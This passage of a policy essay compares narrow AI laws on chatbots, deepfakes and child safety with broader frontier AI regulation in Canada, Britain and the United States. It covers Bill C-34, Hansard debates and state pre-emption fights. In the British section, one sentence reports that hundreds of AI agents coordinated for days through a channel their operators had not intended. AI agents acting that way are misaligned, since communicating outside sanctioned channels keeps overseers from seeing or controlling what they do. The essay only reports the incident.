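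Miller introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June, four months after the shooting. The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and to be open about when they report a user in a crisis (Government of Canada, 2026). JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* calls the reporting rule a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. The rule draws on the positions of both Geist and the McGill researchers, since companies would have to disclose their threshold for reporting but would not have to call the police.

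| Attempt | Main subject | What it did about AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 plan | Five types of harmful content on platforms | Nothing on chatbots | Never became a bill in that form |
| AIDA, 2022 | "High-impact" AI systems | AI was the whole subject | Died in January 2025 |
| Bill C-63, 2024 | Seven types of harmful content on social media | Covered sexual deepfakes but not chatbots | Died in January 2025 |
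| Bill C-34, 2026 | The same seven types, and accounts for under-16s | Covers sexual deepfakes, labels and chatbots | In committee in December 2026 |

### How well the theories fit Canada

Kingdon best explains why a shooting linked to a chatbot changed a social media bill. A solution already existed in C-63, which had proposed a regulator, a set of duties and a list of seven harms. Before the shooting, Taylor Owen's submission to the government's AI strategy task force had recommended covering chatbots. The Grok episode in January had exposed the lack of a Canadian regulator, but ministers were still undecided about including chatbots when the Tumbler Ridge shooting gave them a reason to decide.

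Kingdon's account can fit almost any outcome after the event, which is its weakness. If ministers had written a separate chatbot law, as Geist wanted, the account could have explained that as a different solution meeting the same problem. It is more useful for explaining what the bill leaves out. The chatbot duties in the government's summary cover what a chatbot tells its user and what the company does in a crisis, but not an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer or a model that finds weaknesses in encryption before its release. The shooting did not involve those problems, and the old bill had no solution for them.

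Baumgartner and Jones would notice that responsibility for AI in Canada moved between ministers. Before 2026, the minister who promotes the industry mostly handled AI, and Owen and Hayes complained that splitting online harms and AI between two ministries left a gap that companies could fall into. C-34, the culture minister's child-safety bill, now includes chatbots, but the older view of AI as an economic opportunity survived. Miller did not set a minimum age for chatbots, partly because of their role in education and in the government's AI strategy, according to CP24's *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026). It is also uncertain whether policy has changed suddenly, because after five years Canada still has only a bill.

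Orben's cycle describes the state of the evidence better than the political response. Miller did hand a hard question to experts, and officials told BetaKit that research on harm from chatbots was less robust than research on social media. But the bill regulates chatbots more lightly than social media, which is a reasonable response to weaker evidence. Officials also reused the panel and much of the old bill instead of starting from scratch. The new bill covers both technologies, so attention to chatbots did not displace attention to social media.

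The autumn debates support Downs. His third stage, when people discover what a solution would require of them, began in October. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) describes several days of debate that centred on the ban on accounts for under-16s and the age checks it would require of millions of Canadians. Officials expect the age rules to start six to eight months after the bill becomes law, but the regulator that could exempt safer platforms may need 18 months. Three-quarters of Canadians had favoured a youth ban in a March poll by Angus Reid. That was a single poll about social media, so it can't show whether concern about chatbots rose and fell.

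By December, chatbots had nearly disappeared from the debate. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) spoke to the parliamentary committee mainly about the under-16 ban, the many matters left to regulations, and online hate. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) also focuses on the ban and the definition of hate. The Tumbler Ridge shooting had brought chatbots into the bill, but Miller cited it to the committee in support of regulating social media, as an example of how "this type of hate has real-world consequences".

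The chatbot duties are still in the bill, and the government has the majority to pass it. If it does, the commission will supervise chatbot companies long after most members of Parliament have turned to other issues. The lack of debate is a problem because the commission would have to settle questions that Parliament barely discussed, such as how to distinguish a companion chatbot from a productivity tool.

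### An afternoon in the House of Commons

On 8 September 2026, British MPs dealt in succession with children's online safety and artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The timing was a coincidence, but the government's responses can be compared.

In a statement on nude images of children, Lisa Nandy, the minister responsible for digital policy, said that about 9,000 child sexual abuse offences a year involve an online element (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). In June the government had given technology companies three months to propose protections built into phones and tablets. Nandy said the changes Apple and Google had offered did not meet the scale of the crisis. She promised an act of Parliament requiring device-level protections, but said the government might reconsider if companies solved the problem first.

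The next item in Hansard is headed "Artificial Superintelligence". It was probably a short speech by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, asking for permission to introduce a bill. Backbenchers often make such requests on Tuesdays after ministerial statements, and on the same day *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on a British bill to ban the technology. If the item was a speech rather than a debate, that would also help explain why *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called a November debate the "first". The November debate may still not have been the first, because *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had announced one led by the same MP for 26 October.

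More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Seventy is roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses, a respectable number for a backbench bill but far too few to pass one.

Ministers were also paying attention to advanced AI. The day before, the AI minister had published a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), about the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's own AI Security Institute. Narayan disclosed that in one case hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days through a channel their operators had not intended. The statement listed £115 million for two programmes, on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving agents, promised work on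 security guidance, and mentioned a bill to strengthen the cyber defences of essential services. That bill regulates organisations that an agent might attack. Narayan did not propose a law binding the developers of the most capable models.

Later that month, a peer asked what ministers were doing internationally about superintelligence. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was again that existing regulators deal with most AI systems "at the point of use".

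Ministers therefore promised legislation on children's safety but offered money, research and guidance on frontier AI. One likely reason is that failures of children's safety have visible victims. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Nandy asked for a feature that two companies could add to their phones, while Sobel wanted to stop a line of research that nobody can define precisely. A government could reject Sobel's ban and still require developers to report incidents. Such a duty would be a closer comparison with device-level protections, and ministers offered legislation only for the protections.

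### Do narrow laws lead to broader ones?

Kingdon observed that success in one area often spills over into a neighbouring one, which gives some support to a step-by-step approach. A first law sets a precedent, and its supporters look for the next place to apply it. The law can also create a regulator whose investigators know how to demand documents from a technology company and recognise an empty risk assessment. They would need many of the same skills to check a frontier developer's safety framework.

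In one small example, ministers created Canada's expert panel to fix a social media plan, and four years later its members were ready to advise on chatbots within weeks. Campaigners have also turned to chatbots. McDonald's organisation spent two decades documenting online child sexual abuse before it called for chatbot rules, and in Britain Baroness Kidron moved on to chatbots from children's social media. British ministers also chose to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services instead of writing a new law.

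But in each of these cases the law moved only to the next consumer product. Ofcom's experience with social media helps it supervise a companion chatbot, but it doesn't teach its staff how to test whether a model can defeat encryption. Britain's experts in such testing came from outside online-safety regulation and work at the AI Security Institute, which grew out of commitments made at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety.

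In 2025, 38 American states adopted about 100 AI measures of all kinds, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Only California and New York enacted laws on frontier developers that year, and Illinois has since followed. All three already had deepfake laws, but so did nearly every state without a frontier law. A deepfake law therefore doesn't stop a state from passing a frontier law, but it isn't enough to bring one about.

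### Do they take the place of broader ones?

*Online harms*, the Open Rights Group's response to British government proposals on chatbots and children's access to social media, argues that ministers are "playing whack-a-mole" with individual harms and product features. The digital rights campaign group says ministers took this approach after abandoning comprehensive AI regulation under pressure from large technology companies.

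Limited parliamentary time is the most concrete reason to expect such a trade-off. According to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026), in the week of Nandy's statement the Commons also had two days on a health bill, first debates on civil aviation and social housing bills, and an assisted-dying bill on the Friday. The act she promised will need weeks of such time, including committee work. In October a member of the House of Lords suggested a regular slot for questions on AI because the technology was moving so fast. According to UK Parliament's record, the reply was that a committee had no plans for one and that existing procedures were flexible enough.

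A second reason is that politicians may feel they have dealt with AI. Kingdon wrote that policy windows can close this way, since people who have just passed a law on a problem are reluctant to spend more effort on it. A minister who has regulated chatbots can cite that law to constituents worried about AI, even if it has nothing to do with their worries. This explanation is plausible but hard to observe, because few ministers would give it as their reason for not doing more.

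Canada fits the pattern, since the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) and the online harms bill died on the same day and lawmakers returned only to online harms. Stevenson and da Mota's *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* points out that AIDA spent nearly three years in Parliament without producing an enforceable rule, and argues that the country should coordinate its existing rules before writing new ones. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* notes that provinces and sector regulators have continued without a federal act. Britain has not produced its promised law on the most powerful models either, while its Parliament has legislated repeatedly on intimate images and online safety.

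None of this shows that the narrow laws caused the broad ones to fail. Narrow laws may be what remains when a broad law fails for other reasons. Ministers in both countries want AI investment, and Owen and Hayes say that trade tensions made Canada hesitant to impose new duties on American companies. Those reasons would have counted against AIDA even if nobody had proposed an online harms bill.

Putting them in one bill may not be an improvement. Geist thinks C-63 failed largely because it covered too much, combining rules for platforms with changes to criminal and human rights law. Similarly, the dispute over teenagers' accounts in C-34 could delay the bill's chatbot duties, which few people have objected to.

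Lawmakers also tend to respond more to visible victims than to forecast harms. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 to help a named seven-year-old girl, but $1.14 when the researchers described the same need with statistics. A later, larger replication found no such effect, so the psychological explanation is less certain than its reputation suggests. A simpler, political explanation is that a bereaved family can lobby a minister, speak to journalists and return every year until a law passes, while people whom a future cyberattack might hurt can't organise because they don't know who they are.

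### Child safety and the fight over state AI laws

In the United States dispute over federal pre-emption (Congress overriding state law), the issue of child safety has both protected broad AI laws and given lawmakers a way to do without them.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, supported the idea. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about children and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. The two agreed on a compromise that cut the period to five years and exempted state laws on subjects including children's online safety and the use of a person's likeness, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

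Critics warned that this condition could defeat the exemption, because a company might call almost any child-safety rule a burden. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, saying Congress should not block state protections before passing its own laws on children's safety and privacy. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole measure. Blackburn's main concern was children and artists, but she had also helped preserve every state's power to regulate frontier AI. California used that power less than three months later, when it enacted SB 53.

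President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules but leave in place otherwise lawful state protections for children. The order made no such exception for state laws on catastrophic risk. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remained in force.

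Exempting child-safety laws made sense for the administration, because the threat to those laws was among the strongest arguments against pre-emption. With the exemption, a senator like Blackburn would have less reason to object, and defenders of frontier AI laws would lose some of their most useful allies. The exemption also gives state legislators a reason to write AI rules as child-safety rules where they can. They can do this for companion chatbots, but not for a model that finds flaws in a bank's security. The administration's approach has not prevailed in Congress, where the main frontier AI proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

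California is the best counterexample to the claim that narrow and broad laws compete. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, on frontier developers, on 29 September 2025, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, on 13 October. Senator Scott Wiener sponsored the first and Senator Steve Padilla the second, and neither bill had to wait for the other. New York also enacted both kinds of law in 2025, with safeguards for AI companions in its spring budget and the RAISE Act in December.

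SB 53, however, was a second attempt at frontier regulation, not a sequel to the chatbot law. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked experts for advice. A focus on child safety didn't guarantee success either, since he vetoed a tougher bill on children's use of chatbots the day he signed SB 243. California also has a full-time legislature and many AI researchers, and Newsom signed nearly 800 bills in 2025. A parliament that passes a few dozen acts a year could face a much harder choice about what to regulate.

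### What experiments say about distraction

People have also made the opposite complaint, that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts from the harm it already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms", published in *PNAS* in 2025. In three survey experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks.

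Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. Participants were generally much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about one AI risk means less about another.

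Deepfake and chatbot laws could still reduce concern about catastrophic risks. Weaker worries about a forecast may be easier to displace than strong worries about harms that people see in the news. Reading about a harm is also different from hearing that the government has solved it. To test whether narrow laws create a false sense of safety, researchers would have to tell some participants that a deepfake law had passed, then ask every participant how much they wanted a law on dangerous models. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, whereas a story such as Tumbler Ridge stays in the news for months.

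The results are even weaker evidence about legislators. A survey respondent can describe every risk as very worrying without having to choose between them, but a minister with room for one technology bill has to leave some risks out. Nandy could have been just as worried about superintelligence as about nude images of children and still have promised the same act.
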